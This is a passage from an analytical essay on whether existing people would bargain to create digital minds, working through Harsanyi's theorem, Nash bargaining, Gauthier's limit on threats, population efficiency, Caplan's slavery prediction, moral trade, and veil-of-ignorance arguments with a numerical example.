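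Bargaining resembles utilitarianism in a fixed population for a mathematical reason as well, which comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. Suppose each member of a group ranks risky prospects by expected utility, meaning the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the group as a whole ranks prospects in the same way, and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The group must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities,

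*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

The proof starts from the condition about indifference, which makes the group's utility depend only on its members' utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each member an expected utility halfway between that member's utilities for the two outcomes, and it must also put the group's utility halfway between the group's two values. For other odds, these averages are weighted by the odds. Only weighted sums of the members' utilities meet this requirement for every possible mixture.

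Shulman and Bostrom point out that the theorem does not determine the weights. It does not imply that one person's welfare should count as much as another's, or even define what that would mean, since doubling a person's utility numbers and halving their weight changes nothing. Utilitarians usually want equal weights on a common scale of welfare, and they have to argue for both separately.

Once the bargainers have settled on creating 2,900 digital minds, every efficient division among the humans maximises some weighted sum of their welfare. (A division is efficient if no other would make one of them better off without making another worse off.) Bargaining is one way to set the weights. The Nash solution gives each person a weight of 1 divided by their gain. In the original example everyone gains the same amount, so the weights are equal, and the bargainers divide their 12,100 units as a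 utilitarian would who cared only about those 100 people.

The weights become unequal when some people would have more than others if bargaining failed. Suppose half of the 100 people start with 196 units and a welfare of 14, and the other half with 4 units and a welfare of 2. Their resources still total 10,000. The Nash solution gives each richer person about 220 units and each poorer person about 22, for welfares of 14.8 and 4.7. A planner would choose the same division if she counted a richer person's welfare about 3.2 times as heavily as a poorer person's. If she counted everyone equally, she would give each person 121 units, and the richer half would refuse because their welfare would fall from 14 to 11.

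Shulman and Bostrom object that methods that weight everyone's preferences equally leave out what each party could get without an agreement, so a party with good alternatives may reject the result. Weighting by bargaining power avoids that problem, but Shulman and Bostrom think it comes perilously close to "might makes right".

Harsanyi's theorem applies to a fixed list of people, and its results depend on who is on the list. If the list contains only the 100 existing people, the group must be indifferent between any two prospects that are equally good for all 100, however many digital minds either contains and however well or badly they live. The digital minds therefore have zero weight, whereas a total utilitarian wants each of them to have the same weight as a human. Bargaining can't give them that weight, because it bases a person's weight on what they can get by refusing, and a mind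 that doesn't exist can't refuse anything.

Total utilitarians therefore need an argument that does not rely on bargaining. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) prove one theorem for a fixed population and another for a population that can vary. They rely partly on statewise dominance, the principle that one policy is better than another if its result is better whatever happens.

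Rusonik and Gilboa (2025) find three conditions under which a planner would rank populations of different sizes by adding up a number for each person. Their planner treats individuals in the same position as interchangeable, which seems reasonable because the planner is considering the far future and none of these people has been conceived yet. But the bargain includes 100 people who already exist, and a self-interested person has no reason to treat their own life as interchangeable with one that might begin in its place.

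### Who takes part

Whether someone can refuse depends partly on when the talks begin. Suppose the 2,900 digital minds already exist and each securely holds 1 unit, while each of the 100 humans securely holds 121. If someone proposes equal shares of 5 units, every digital mind will accept and every human will refuse. Since agreement has to be unanimous, nothing changes. Bargaining, unlike adding up welfare, protects whatever people can keep by refusing, including each digital mind's minimum of 1 unit.

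A being that can never make agreements gets no protection of its own from this kind of bargaining, even after it exists. The philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from rational agreement, accepted this about animals. According to *Saving the drowning child is not a self-sacrifice*, he could derive rights for them only indirectly, from the preferences of powerful agents who cared what happened to them. The post applies the same reasoning to hedonium, a hypothetical material that would produce as much pleasure as possible and might have no memory, senses or personality. A hedonistic utilitarian might want to turn the whole galaxy into hedonium, but people who bargained knowing they were people would have little reason to set anything aside for it.

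### Unanimity and majority rule

The third premise gives every bargainer a veto. Under majority rule, a proposal for replacement or impoverishment, as the table defines them, would still lose by 100 votes to none, because all 100 people would be worse off. But a majority could create the 2,900 digital minds and take the shares of a minority. If 60 people killed the other 40, each would have about 202 units and a welfare of 14.2. If they left the 40 alive with 1 unit each, each of the 60 would give up less than a unit, and their welfare would still round to 14.2. They could also rob the minority without creating digital minds, which would give each of the 60 a welfare of 12.9.

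The 60 could not count on staying together. The other 40 could invite 11 of them into a new majority of 51, in which each member would have about 237 units and a welfare of 15.4. The 49 people left out could then try the same tactic.

Self-interested people who didn't know which side they would end up on would have good reason to reject majority rule. With a 60 per cent chance of a welfare of 14.2 and a 40 per cent chance of 1, their expected welfare would be 8.9, less than the 10 they have with no digital minds. If the majority killed the minority, it would fall to 8.5. This result depends on each extra unit of resources adding less welfare than the one before. If welfare rose in direct proportion to resources, a 60 per cent chance of 201 units and a 40 per cent chance of 1 unit would be worth the same as a guaranteed 121 units.

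Vetoes also let any one person hold up a deal that would benefit everyone. One person could refuse addition unless the other 99 stayed at 100 units each and gave her the rest. She would have 2,200 units and a welfare of 46.9. The others would be no worse off than without a deal, and each of them could make the same demand. The Nash solution divides the gains equally when the bargainers' positions are alike, but in real talks several people might insist on the largest share until the deal collapsed.

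*The Invisible Nation* considers what a group could do about someone who refuses to sign an agreement that lets the police arrest criminals. Until he signed, the others could exclude him from their agreement not to murder one another. The post drops this idea as too close to blackmail and suggests a trade instead. If there were 100 agreements, each opposed by a different one per cent of the population, each group could give up its one objection in return for the other 99 agreements. This could overcome many vetoes, but it could not persuade a selfish person to accept replacement, because she would not be alive to benefit from the other agreements.

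### When refusing leads to something worse

The threat to leave someone outside the agreement against murder works because a person who refuses would lose its protection and could no longer count on a welfare of 10. The argument therefore has a serious weakness, since nothing guarantees that failed talks will leave everyone as they were.

If failure to agree means a race to make copies that leaves every existing person at a welfare of 1, they will all accept any deal that gives them more than 1. For example, all 100 would accept a deal that gives each human 4 units and a welfare of 2 and leaves 14,600 units for digital minds, even though they would be far worse off than they are now.

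If existing people are free to propose any division, the Nash solution still gives each of them 121 units, because the threat of the race weakens them all equally. So they would not necessarily choose to live on 4 units. The race produces worse terms only if someone can exploit it, perhaps by making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Someone might also expect to end the race well off. Suppose one of the 100 owns most of the computers and would end the race with 2,500 units and a welfare of 50, while each of the others would end it with a welfare of 1. The Nash solution then gives the owner about 2,670 units and each of the other 99 about 95. Those 99 would each accept the resulting welfare of 9.8, which is less than they have now.

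### Gauthier's limit on threats

If any disagreement point can count, people have an incentive to make one another's worse. Someone who can credibly threaten to kill the other 99 lowers their disagreement point to 0 and can demand almost anything. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to exclude such threats with a condition, adapted from John Locke, that forbids people to improve their own position by making someone else's worse. To tell whether one person has made another worse off, he asked how the other would have fared in that person's absence.

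Under this test, a threat to kill doesn't affect the disagreement point, because the others would have kept their welfare of 10 if the person making it had been absent. The test also applies to past wrongs, so someone who has stolen 50 units from a neighbour can't count them as his own when bargaining begins.

Gauthier thought that self-interested people had reason to insist on this condition, and he illustrated it with a story about masters and slaves. The masters spend a great deal on guards and chains, and the slaves suffer under them. Both sides would seem to gain if the masters freed the slaves in return for a promise to go on serving. But once free, the slaves would have no reason to keep a promise they made only to escape coercion. Gauthier concluded that rational people would keep to a bargain only if it started from a position that nobody had reached by force.

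Gauthier's condition is harder to apply to a copying race. If the people who make the copies seize other people's energy and land, they clearly violate it. If they only offer cheap labour, others lose income through competition, and Gauthier described a perfectly competitive market as free of moral constraint. The protection might then depend on where someone's 100 units come from. A person who owns 100 units of land and energy could keep them throughout the race, while a person who earns 100 units by working could see that income fall to the minimum without anyone violating the condition.

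Gauthier's condition sets out which bargains people have reason to respect, but it doesn't physically prevent anyone from making a threat. It therefore supports the refusal argument only if the bargainers observe it or somebody enforces it.

### Bargainers who care about others

The second premise, that each person ranks outcomes by their own welfare alone, has to hold almost exactly. Suppose each bargainer also gives some small weight *a* to every unit of anyone else's welfare, human or digital. From the point of view of one of the 100 people, the four outcomes are then worth:

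| Outcome | Value to one bargainer |
|---|---|
| No digital minds | 10 + 990*a* |
| Addition | 11 + 3,989*a* |
| Impoverishment | 1 + 14,999*a* |
| Replacement | 15,000*a* |

A person prefers impoverishment to having no digital minds once *a* is more than about 1/1,557, and prefers it to addition once *a* is more than about 1/1,101. Once *a* is just over 1/1,001, they prefer even replacement to addition. Most people would call someone who valued a stranger's welfare at a thousandth of their own extremely selfish, but that person would rather live in poverty among 14,900 digital minds than have no digital minds. The commenter's "mostly-selfish" agents might therefore accept what the comment predicts they would oppose, if their concern for others grows in proportion to the number of people it covers.

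People's concern for others often does not grow in proportion to how many there are. People seem willing to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000, perhaps because saving either number lets them feel that they have helped. Someone whose concern for digital minds worked this way would not give up nine-tenths of their own welfare just because there were thousands of those minds.

People who care only a little about others might also agree to sacrifices that none of them would make alone. *The Invisible Nation* uses world hunger as an example. If ending it cost $50 billion a year, half a billion people could pay for it by giving $2 a week each, and many might do so if they knew the others would.

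The same reasoning applies to impoverishment. Suppose everyone has *a* = 1/1,000, and the choice is between addition and going on to impoverishment. If one person alone gave up one of her 121 units, she would lose about 0.045 of her own welfare to create a life worth 0.001 to her, so she would keep the unit. If all 100 people gave up 120 units each, she would lose 10, but the 12,000 new lives would be worth 12 to her. The other humans' losses would take away about 1, so she would come out slightly ahead and vote for the deal.

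One purely selfish person could veto an agreement covering everyone, but could not stop the other 99 from giving away their own shares. If those 99 kept 1 unit each, they could run another 11,880 digital minds while the selfish person kept 121 units. People who care about others can be at a disadvantage even when nobody intends to exploit them, because they will accept a deal that gives them less.

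Spite has the opposite effect. If a bargainer disliked every gain to a particular neighbour as much as the neighbour enjoyed it, and cared about nothing else, she would veto addition as well, since it would raise the neighbour's welfare from 10 to 11.

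## Terms on which existing people would agree to create digital minds

People who refuse to be sacrificed for digital minds may still want to create some. In the example, addition would raise everyone's welfare from 10 to 11, so all 100 people prefer it to having no digital minds, even if they value digital minds only for their labour.

Addition is one of many deals that would benefit everyone. The humans could pay each of the 2,900 minds 1.5 units instead of 1, and each human would still have 106.5 units and a welfare of 10.3. To tell whether a deal like this misses possible gains, the bargainers need a standard of efficiency that still works when the deal determines who will exist.

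### Efficiency when the population is a choice

Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Applying this test requires comparing how each person fares in the two outcomes, which is impossible if the outcomes contain different people. Suppose that in one outcome two people each consume one unit of a good, and in another only one of them is born and consumes two units. The person born in both prefers the second outcome, but it is unclear how well off to count the person who is never born in it.

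Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2007), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, proposed two ways round this problem. Write I(*z*) for the set of people born in outcome *z*, and *u*ᵢ(*z*) for the welfare of person *i* in that outcome. The outcome *z* is A-efficient if there is no other feasible outcome *z*′ such that

*u*ᵢ(*z*′) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*z*) for everyone in both I(*z*) and I(*z*′), and

*u*ᵢ(*z*′) > *u*ᵢ(*z*) for at least one of those people.

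The A stands for "alive". An outcome is P-efficient (P for "population") if no feasible alternative meets the same two conditions for all potential people, including those never born. An alternative A-dominates or P-dominates the original outcome if it meets the corresponding conditions.

A-efficiency counts only people who exist in both outcomes, though others can matter indirectly if someone who is present cares about them, as a parent might. P-efficiency requires a figure for the welfare of people who never exist, and Golosov and colleagues take no position on what it should be. People who are never born make no choices from which economists could infer their preferences, so the set of P-efficient outcomes depends on an arbitrary assumption. If any life is assumed to be better than never being born, no population can be too large by the P-efficiency standard, because every smaller population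 harms the people it leaves out.

A different weakness of the A-test is that the group whose welfare counts changes from one comparison to the next. For example, suppose 100 humans and 2,900 digital minds share 15,000 units equally, giving each a welfare of 2.24. Having no digital minds A-dominates equal sharing, because only the humans are alive in both outcomes and their welfare is 10 instead of 2.24. Addition A-dominates having no digital minds. But addition does not A-dominate equal sharing if the same 2,900 minds exist in both, since their welfare would fall from 2.24 to 1. Golosov and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons can form a cycle and leave no A-efficient outcome. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, an arbitrarily small change in people's preferences is enough to restore one.

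### The four outcomes under each test

In the model Golosov and colleagues use, the first generation is alive in every feasible outcome, so the question of killing doesn't arise, but it does for replacement. If the A-test left out the dead, it would treat murder as an improvement. Starting from addition, 99 of the humans could kill the hundredth and divide the 12,100 units among themselves. Each would have about 122 units instead of 121, and nobody still in the comparison would be worse off. To avoid this, the test has to count a killed person as alive in both outcomes, with a welfare of 0 in the one where they are killed.

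Suppose also that any digital mind in a smaller population would exist in the larger ones too. Addition then A-dominates each of the other three outcomes. The humans have a welfare of 11 under addition, compared with 10, 1 or 0 under the others, and the 2,900 minds that also exist under impoverishment and replacement have a welfare of 1 in all three. Nothing A-dominates addition, because keeping every human at 121 units takes 12,100 units. The humans can obtain that much only by creating at least 2,900 minds, and those minds need everything that is left.

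The P-test gives different results. If never existing counts as a welfare of 0, addition still P-dominates having no digital minds, because both the humans and the 2,900 minds gain. But addition does not P-dominate impoverishment, because 12,000 minds would go from a welfare of 1 to never existing, and it does not P-dominate replacement for the same reason. The table also shows the results if never existing counts as a welfare of 2, so that a life at 1 is worse than no life.

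| Outcome | A-efficient | P-efficient, uncreated minds at 0 | P-efficient, uncreated minds at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No digital minds | No | No | Yes |
| Addition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impoverishment | No | Yes | No |
| Replacement | No | Yes | No |

If not being created is valued at 2, having no digital minds becomes P-efficient. 2,900 minds would need 4 units each to be no worse off than if they had never existed, leaving only 34 for each human. Impoverishment and replacement now fail because addition spares thousands of minds a life valued at 1. The value assigned to not being created, which nobody can measure, has thus reversed three of the four verdicts. The A-test doesn't need that value, and it better suits a bargain among existing people because nobody else has a veto in such a bargain.

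An outcome can be A-efficient even if the creator would prefer another. Golosov and colleagues describe a parent with 100 units whose children cost 24 units each to raise. The parent's utility is the sum of the square roots of what each family member consumes. She would most like two children, with about 17 units for each of the three family members, for a utility of about 12.5. Having one child, with 38 units each, gives her 12.3 but is still A-efficient, because adding a second child would be an improvement only if the first kept at least 38 units. The parent and the second child would then have 7 each, and the parent's utility would fall to 11.5.

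That protects the first child only because the same child exists in both outcomes. Creators of digital minds might be able to choose from any number of possible minds. If they have promised one mind 2 units, they can create a different mind instead, give it 1 unit and keep the other unit. Neither mind is alive in both outcomes, so the A-test counts only the humans' gain. If creators can always substitute minds, every A-efficient outcome in the example has exactly 2,900 digital minds with 1 unit each.

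The test also doesn't determine how the humans should divide their 12,100 units. An outcome in which one person takes them all and lets the other 99 die would be A-efficient, because keeping any of them alive would leave him with at least one unit less. The veto rules this out, and the Nash solution still gives each person 121 units.

### When private decisions are efficient

People might not need to agree on the number of digital minds if their separate decisions would produce an efficient number anyway. Golosov and colleagues prove a version of the first welfare theorem, the standard result that competitive markets leave no opportunity for mutual benefit unused. In their model, each member of the first generation heads a dynasty made up of that person and all their potential descendants. The 2007 paper proves the theorem for models like one by Robert Barro and Gary Becker, in which parents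 care about their own consumption and about the number and welfare of their children. A 2006 version gives more general conditions:

1. Each dynasty takes market prices as given.
2. Dynasties affect one another only through prices.
3. Within a dynasty, nobody's consumption harms anyone else.
4. Each dynasty uses its budget so that no member could gain without another losing.

If the founders also always want more for themselves, the resulting population is A-efficient when the fourth condition compares family members by the A-test, and P-efficient when it uses the P-test. Suppose, for contradiction, that another feasible outcome were better. At current prices, at least one dynasty could not afford its part of that outcome, since otherwise it would already have chosen it, and no dynasty could get its part for less than it now spends. Added up across all dynasties, the better outcome would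 cost more than everything the economy can produce, so it could not be feasible.

According to the theorem, crowding alone does not make a population inefficiently large. When parents have more children, wages fall and land becomes more expensive, but employers and landowners gain what workers lose in wages. Similarly, copying might ruin most of Hanson's contract lawyers without being inefficient, because their clients would get cheaper contracts. Existing people with a veto could therefore reject a future that an efficient market would produce.

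Pollution is different because it harms people directly. In an example from Golosov and colleagues, a tax on pollution produces a P-efficient outcome, but people still have too many children by the A-test. A-efficiency generally requires a tax on children as well. If running digital minds overheated a shared planet, existing people might have a similar reason to tax each new mind as well as the heat.

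### Who owns what a copy earns

The requirement that each dynasty use its budget efficiently is demanding, because parents and children have to share the costs and benefits of a birth before the child exists. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2012), in *Property Rights and Efficiency in OLG Models with Endogenous Fertility*, examine what happens when the law prevents this. (OLG stands for "overlapping generations", meaning that old and young people are alive together.)

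In the simplest example, people have an income in middle age and live on their savings when they are old. Firms invest those savings in equipment, but can produce nothing without young workers to use it. Raising a child is costly, and parents get no pleasure from it. If children own everything they earn, nobody chooses to have children. When the middle-aged grow old, there are no young workers, so firms produce nothing and the savings are worthless. No family can solve the problem alone, because one family's children make no noticeable difference to the size of the workforce.

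Now suppose the law gives parents part of each child's wages. Parents will have children until raising another one pays no better than saving. The parents are better off in old age, and the children are better off too if their lives are better than never being born. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt describe the original problem as a missing market. A child might be willing to pay her parents back for having her, but she can't sign a contract before she is born, and afterwards she has no reason to.

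Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's full model includes parents who love their children. The law sets a minimum transfer from parents to each child, which can be negative if children owe their parents money. They prove that the outcome is A-efficient and P-efficient if and only if this minimum does not constrain the parents. If parents would like to give less or take more than the law allows, too few children are born. A state pension can solve this problem if it depends on how many children someone has. An ordinary pension doesn't, because parents ignore the contributions their children will make to other people's pensions.

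Digital minds can't sign contracts before they exist either. In the example, 2,900 minds bring in 5,000 units, or about 1.72 each. Each needs 1 unit to run, which leaves 0.72. Suppose that creating a mind also costs its creator 0.2 units, which the example has ignored so far, and that each human is considering making 29 minds. If the minds own all their earnings, each human would lose 5.8 units by creating them, so selfish humans create none and everyone stays at a welfare of 10.

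If creators can take 0.4 units from each mind's earnings, each human gains 5.8 units and reaches a welfare of 10.3. Each mind keeps about 1.32 units and has a welfare of 1.15. If creators take all 0.72 units that each mind earns above the minimum, each human has about 115 units and a welfare of 10.7, and the minds live on the minimum. Selfish creators would prefer to take all of it, but any claim above 0.2 units makes creation worthwhile for them. Above that level, a larger ownership claim only changes how creators and minds divide the surplus.

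A creator who owns the earnings and pays the running costs also has a reason to stop creating minds. In the example, the 2,901st mind brings in nothing extra and costs a unit to run, so nobody would create it for profit. The creator loses this reason to stop if someone else pays the running costs. Shulman and Bostrom consider a state that pays everyone, human or digital, the same basic income. Rapid copying would soon drive the payment below what a human needs to survive. They compare this to a machine that lets people make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. They expect that any society with such a machine would limit its use, perhaps by requiring parents to deposit enough money to support the child or by issuing a limited number of permits. Existing people could write similar limits into an agreement about digital minds.

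### Caplan's prediction of slavery

Someone could own part of what a mind earns without controlling its life. However, Golosov and colleagues observe that if the founder of a dynasty can dictate everything the descendants do, an efficient outcome is guaranteed whatever family members want, though they call this a very extreme case. The economist Bryan Caplan thought something close to such control was likely for emulations. In a July 2016 blog post, during a dispute with Hanson, he predicted that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality.

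Caplan argued that most people would not regard emulations as human, and that the law would reflect this. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies would wake up in. With no moral or legal barriers, they would decide out of self-interest, and slavery would be an option. Caplan thought that the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know how much each worker can do. Copying would remove that uncertainty. An employer could run a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, and then threaten every later copy with terrible pain unless it matched their performance. Creators would also choose docile people to copy, so they would have little reason to fear a revolt.

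Caplan doubted that emulations would be conscious. If they weren't, he thought the future he predicted would be wonderful, with humans rich and safe and nobody suffering. A commenter objected that threatening emulations with torture makes sense only if they can feel it. The threat could still work, because an unconscious emulation would act like the original brain and might work harder to avoid pain it couldn't feel. But if emulations are conscious, as the example assumes, the future Caplan predicted would be terrible.

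Peter McCluskey, another commenter, doubted that slavery would be profitable. A human owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them alone for three or four years of their own time, which he compared to the longest sea voyages of past centuries. The fastest emulated managers might work for thousands of years between inspections. A company that kept them under close human control would lose out to companies that let them use their own judgement. This objection is good where emulations run fast and do varied work, but weaker for routine work, where testing a few copies predicts what the rest can do, and for early emulations that run no faster than humans.

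So far, the example has excluded slavery by making every life worth living. Suppose cruelty raises what the 2,900 minds bring in from 5,000 units to 6,000 and lowers each mind's welfare from 1 to −5. Each human would have 131 units and a welfare of 11.4, so purely selfish bargainers would all choose cruelty over addition. The cruel outcome would also A-dominate having no digital minds, because only the humans are alive in both. But if uncreated minds have a welfare of 0, it would not P-dominate having none, since the slaves would be better off never existing. An outcome can therefore be A-efficient among humans even if everyone they create is miserable.

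Very little concern for others would change the vote. Cruelty raises each human's welfare by less than half a point and lowers the minds' total welfare by 17,400 points, so someone who gave other individuals' welfare more than about 1/39,000 of the weight of their own would reject it. In practice, though, mild empathy may not offer much protection. Caplan allows that people feel it for animals, but Shulman and Bostrom describe the abuse of animals today as widespread and horrific.

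### A small share for humans

In every deal considered so far, humans keep almost everything that the digital minds don't need to survive. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise instead gives digital minds all but 0.01 per cent of resources. They argue that, before anyone knows which side will prevail, it is attractive to make this compromise more likely and a complete takeover by either side less likely. This would reduce the damage if one side's moral view turned out to be wrong, and would avoid some of the conflict between them. They would also include measures against creating minds that suffer, because both sides could support these while giving up little.

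Purely selfish humans would not propose such a deal, because they would not benefit from giving digital minds more than the minds need to do their work. At least one bargainer has to want digital minds to flourish. Whether that person can get most of the resources depends on how quickly additional resources stop making the others better off.

Under the square-root formula, humans would still give up a lot of welfare in the compromise. Someone who gets 0.01 per cent of a fortune has only 1 per cent of the welfare that the whole fortune would give them, since the square root of 0.0001 is 0.01. To get 90 per cent of that welfare, they would need 81 per cent of the fortune. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might find the compromise at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, but that would require human welfare to level off much sooner as wealth rises.

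Suppose a person with *x* units of resources has a welfare of 20*x*/(*x* + 100). Their welfare is still 10 with 100 units, but it rises to 18 with 900 units and can never exceed 20. If a future society had 900 million units, 0.01 per cent of those units would be enough to give each of the 100 humans 900. Each human would then have 90 per cent of the welfare they would get from having everything.

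Now suppose one of the 100 people cares only about digital minds and values every unit spent on them equally. If the group reaches no deal on the 900 million units, everyone stays at 100. With the formula that levels off, the Nash solution gives her about 95 per cent of the total to spend on digital minds. The other 99 get about 414,000 units each, which brings them to within 0.01 of the highest welfare they can have. With the square-root formula, she gets only about 2 per cent. She gets so much with the first formula because extra resources hardly benefit the others once they are nearly satisfied.

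### Moral trade and threats

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine deals like this in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. They use "moral trade" to mean an exchange that people make in order to make the world better. For example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. On a much larger scale, people with ordinary moral views could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians had all other reachable galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, even if one was much smaller than the other.

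Two groups can also gain by using the same resources for both their purposes. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create minds that are both blissful and wise. Those who care about digital minds could pay others to treat them better, and Forethought expects even a minority to achieve a lot this way if better treatment is cheap.

The cruelty example shows how much people might have to give up for this. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people want to prevent the cruelty and the other 50 are indifferent. Without cruelty, the humans have 12,100 units to divide. The indifferent half will agree if they still get 131 units each, which leaves 111 for each of the others. Those who care give up about 0.9 points of welfare each compared with the cruel outcome. They would accept this together if they gave the minds' welfare more than about 1/19,000 of the weight of their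 own. If only ten people cared, they would have to live on 31 units each so that the other 90 could still get 131.

Two sides gain much less from trade when both want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. Forethought gives the example of two people who value worship above all but worship different gods. They may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with an environmentalist. Similarly, two groups that want to fill the universe with different kinds of digital mind may do little better than to divide the resources and each use its own share.

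Selfish wants may not level off either. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more galaxies than a rival, and would then keep asking for more. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, instead represents a person whose selfish wants do level off with the formula *U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves, *y* is what they spend on others, and each addition to *x* is worth less than the one before. Once such people are rich enough, they spend almost everything extra on others.

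Present-day billionaires provide weak evidence that great wealth does not lead people to devote most of their income to others. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. However, billionaires probably reinvest most of what they earn, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest in a footnote that giving may make up 20 to 50 per cent of what billionaires spend.

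Forethought points out that the timing of the bargain also matters. People who are not yet rich may settle for a modest guaranteed fortune, as the 99 people in the Nash calculation did. If each of them already securely owned 9 million units, their welfare would be so close to 20 that the person who cared about digital minds would have almost nothing to offer. People who still wanted more at that level of wealth would be harder to buy out.

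Threats are a more serious danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat animals. The same tactic would work with digital minds. Suppose someone threatens to create 100 minds with a welfare of −50 each, and one of the people with 121 units gives other individuals' welfare a thousandth of the weight of her own. The threatened suffering would be as bad for her as losing 5 points of her own welfare, so she would hand over up to about 85 units to prevent it. A purely selfish person would hand over nothing. So if people care enough about digital minds to share resources with them, others can use that concern to extort resources.

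Even a few such threats, if carried out, could do enough harm to outweigh much of what trade had achieved, especially on moral views that count suffering more heavily than happiness. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, and giving a small share of resources to people whose moral views are easy to satisfy. But Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

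## What changes if possible people take part behind a veil of ignorance

The people in these bargains know that they are human and know what they own, so someone with most of the computers can hold out for better terms. A veil of ignorance removes such advantages. In this thought experiment, people choose the rules of their society without knowing which person in it they will turn out to be. They can be just as selfish as before, but they don't know whose interests are their own.

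### Rawls's veil and Harsanyi's

The philosopher John Rawls made the veil of ignorance famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His parties know general facts about economics, psychology and the sciences, but nothing about their own talents, class, wealth, values or place in history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* contrasts them with the parties in John Locke's social contract, who know all these things about themselves. Most of Locke's parties would probably give up equal political rights to gain the benefits of political society, so he could accept a state as legitimate even if only men with enough property could vote. Rawls thought that a fair agreement had to exclude this kind of knowledge, and that principles chosen from a fair position are themselves fair.

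John Harsanyi, whose theorem about weighted sums came up earlier, had the parties assume that they are equally likely to be anyone. In a society of *n* people, the expected welfare of each party is then

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*,

which is the society's average welfare. When the population is fixed, the outcome with the highest average also has the highest total, so a selfish person behind this veil chooses as a utilitarian would.

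In the earlier case, half of the 100 people start with 196 units and half with 4, and the Nash solution gives each person in the richer half a welfare of 14.8 and each person in the poorer half 4.7. Behind the veil, each person has an even chance of being in either half, so the Nash solution gives them an expected welfare of about 9.8. Equal shares, which the richer half refused before, would give everyone 11, so all 100 now vote for them.

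Rawls rejected equal probabilities and proposed maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst position is least bad. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, suggest that the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Rawls offered maximin as a rule of thumb for people who care very little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and such people would very plausibly make the same choices if they used equal probabilities.

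In *The Multiverse and the Veil*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas uses two principles to argue that a choice affecting many people should be treated like a gamble for one. *Teru Thomas on the Veil of Ignorance* (2023), a blog post, works through a version with three. Suppose we can either give Alice 10 and Bert −1, or give both of them 0. Compare this with a case where a fair coin decides which of two other people, Ann and Bob, gets the 10 and which gets the −1. However the coin lands, one person gets 10 and the other gets −1, just as with Alice and Bert. Under Thomas's principle of statewise impartiality, we should therefore choose the same way in both cases.

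Kate, who is on her own, has an even chance of 10 or −1, the same prospects as Ann and Bob. Thomas imagines that each of the three has a guardian angel who cares about nobody else, and all three angels would give the same advice. His second principle, person-based choice, says that we should therefore treat Kate's case like Ann and Bob's. Together, the two principles imply that we should choose for Alice and Bert as we would for a single person with an even chance of being either. That person's expected welfare is 4.5, so we should take the first option even though Bert loses by it.

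Thomas limits the argument to reasons that come from what is good for people, and sets aside rights, special duties and any objection to inequality. This excludes a right not to be killed, which many people would appeal to first when objecting to replacement.

### Who takes part

If only the 100 existing people are behind the veil, they still refuse. Each knows that they are human, though not which human, and every human does best under addition, with a welfare of 11. They would not even draw lots to kill one of their number and share out that person's units. The survivors would each have a welfare of 11.06, but a 1 per cent chance of death lowers the expected welfare to 10.9.

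According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, Rawls gave the first systematic account of obligations to future people within a theory of justice. He assumed that the parties behind the veil all belong to one generation but don't know which. *Justice and Future Generations* explains that he thought an assembly of everyone who ever lives would stretch fantasy too far, since anyone should be able to take up the parties' position at any time by reasoning as they do. The article calls this line somewhat arbitrary, because an assembly of everyone now living is also a fantasy.

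A more inclusive veil would cover every possible person. Suppose all the digital minds in the example come from a pool of 15,000 possible minds. Together with the 100 humans, that makes 15,100 parties, and each has an equal chance of being any of them. If never existing counts as a welfare of 0, a party's expected welfare is the total welfare of the outcome divided by 15,100. The divisor is the same for every outcome, so the parties rank outcomes by total welfare. Like a total utilitarian, they rank impoverishment and replacement joint first.

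A third possibility is that the parties are all the people who ever exist under whatever rules are adopted. Each party then knows that she exists and has an equal chance of being any of these people, so her expected welfare is their average welfare. This average includes people killed in the replacement, because they existed.

| Who takes part | No digital minds | Addition | Impoverishment | Replacement |
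|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 existing people | 10 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| All 15,100 possible people, never existing counts as 0 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All 15,100 possible people, never existing counts as 2 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Everyone who actually exists | 10 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.99 |

The third row shows how much the parties' choice depends on the value assigned to never existing. If that value is *v*, each life created changes a party's expected welfare by (*u* − *v*)/15,100, so the parties rank outcomes as they would under a critical-level view with its level at *v*. If *v* is 2, they prefer a future with no digital minds. Including possible people behind the veil therefore doesn't lead to total utilitarianism unless something else shows that *v* is 0. Thomas calls 0 the simplest assumption for a person who might not exist, and confirms that it leads to maximising expected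 total welfare.

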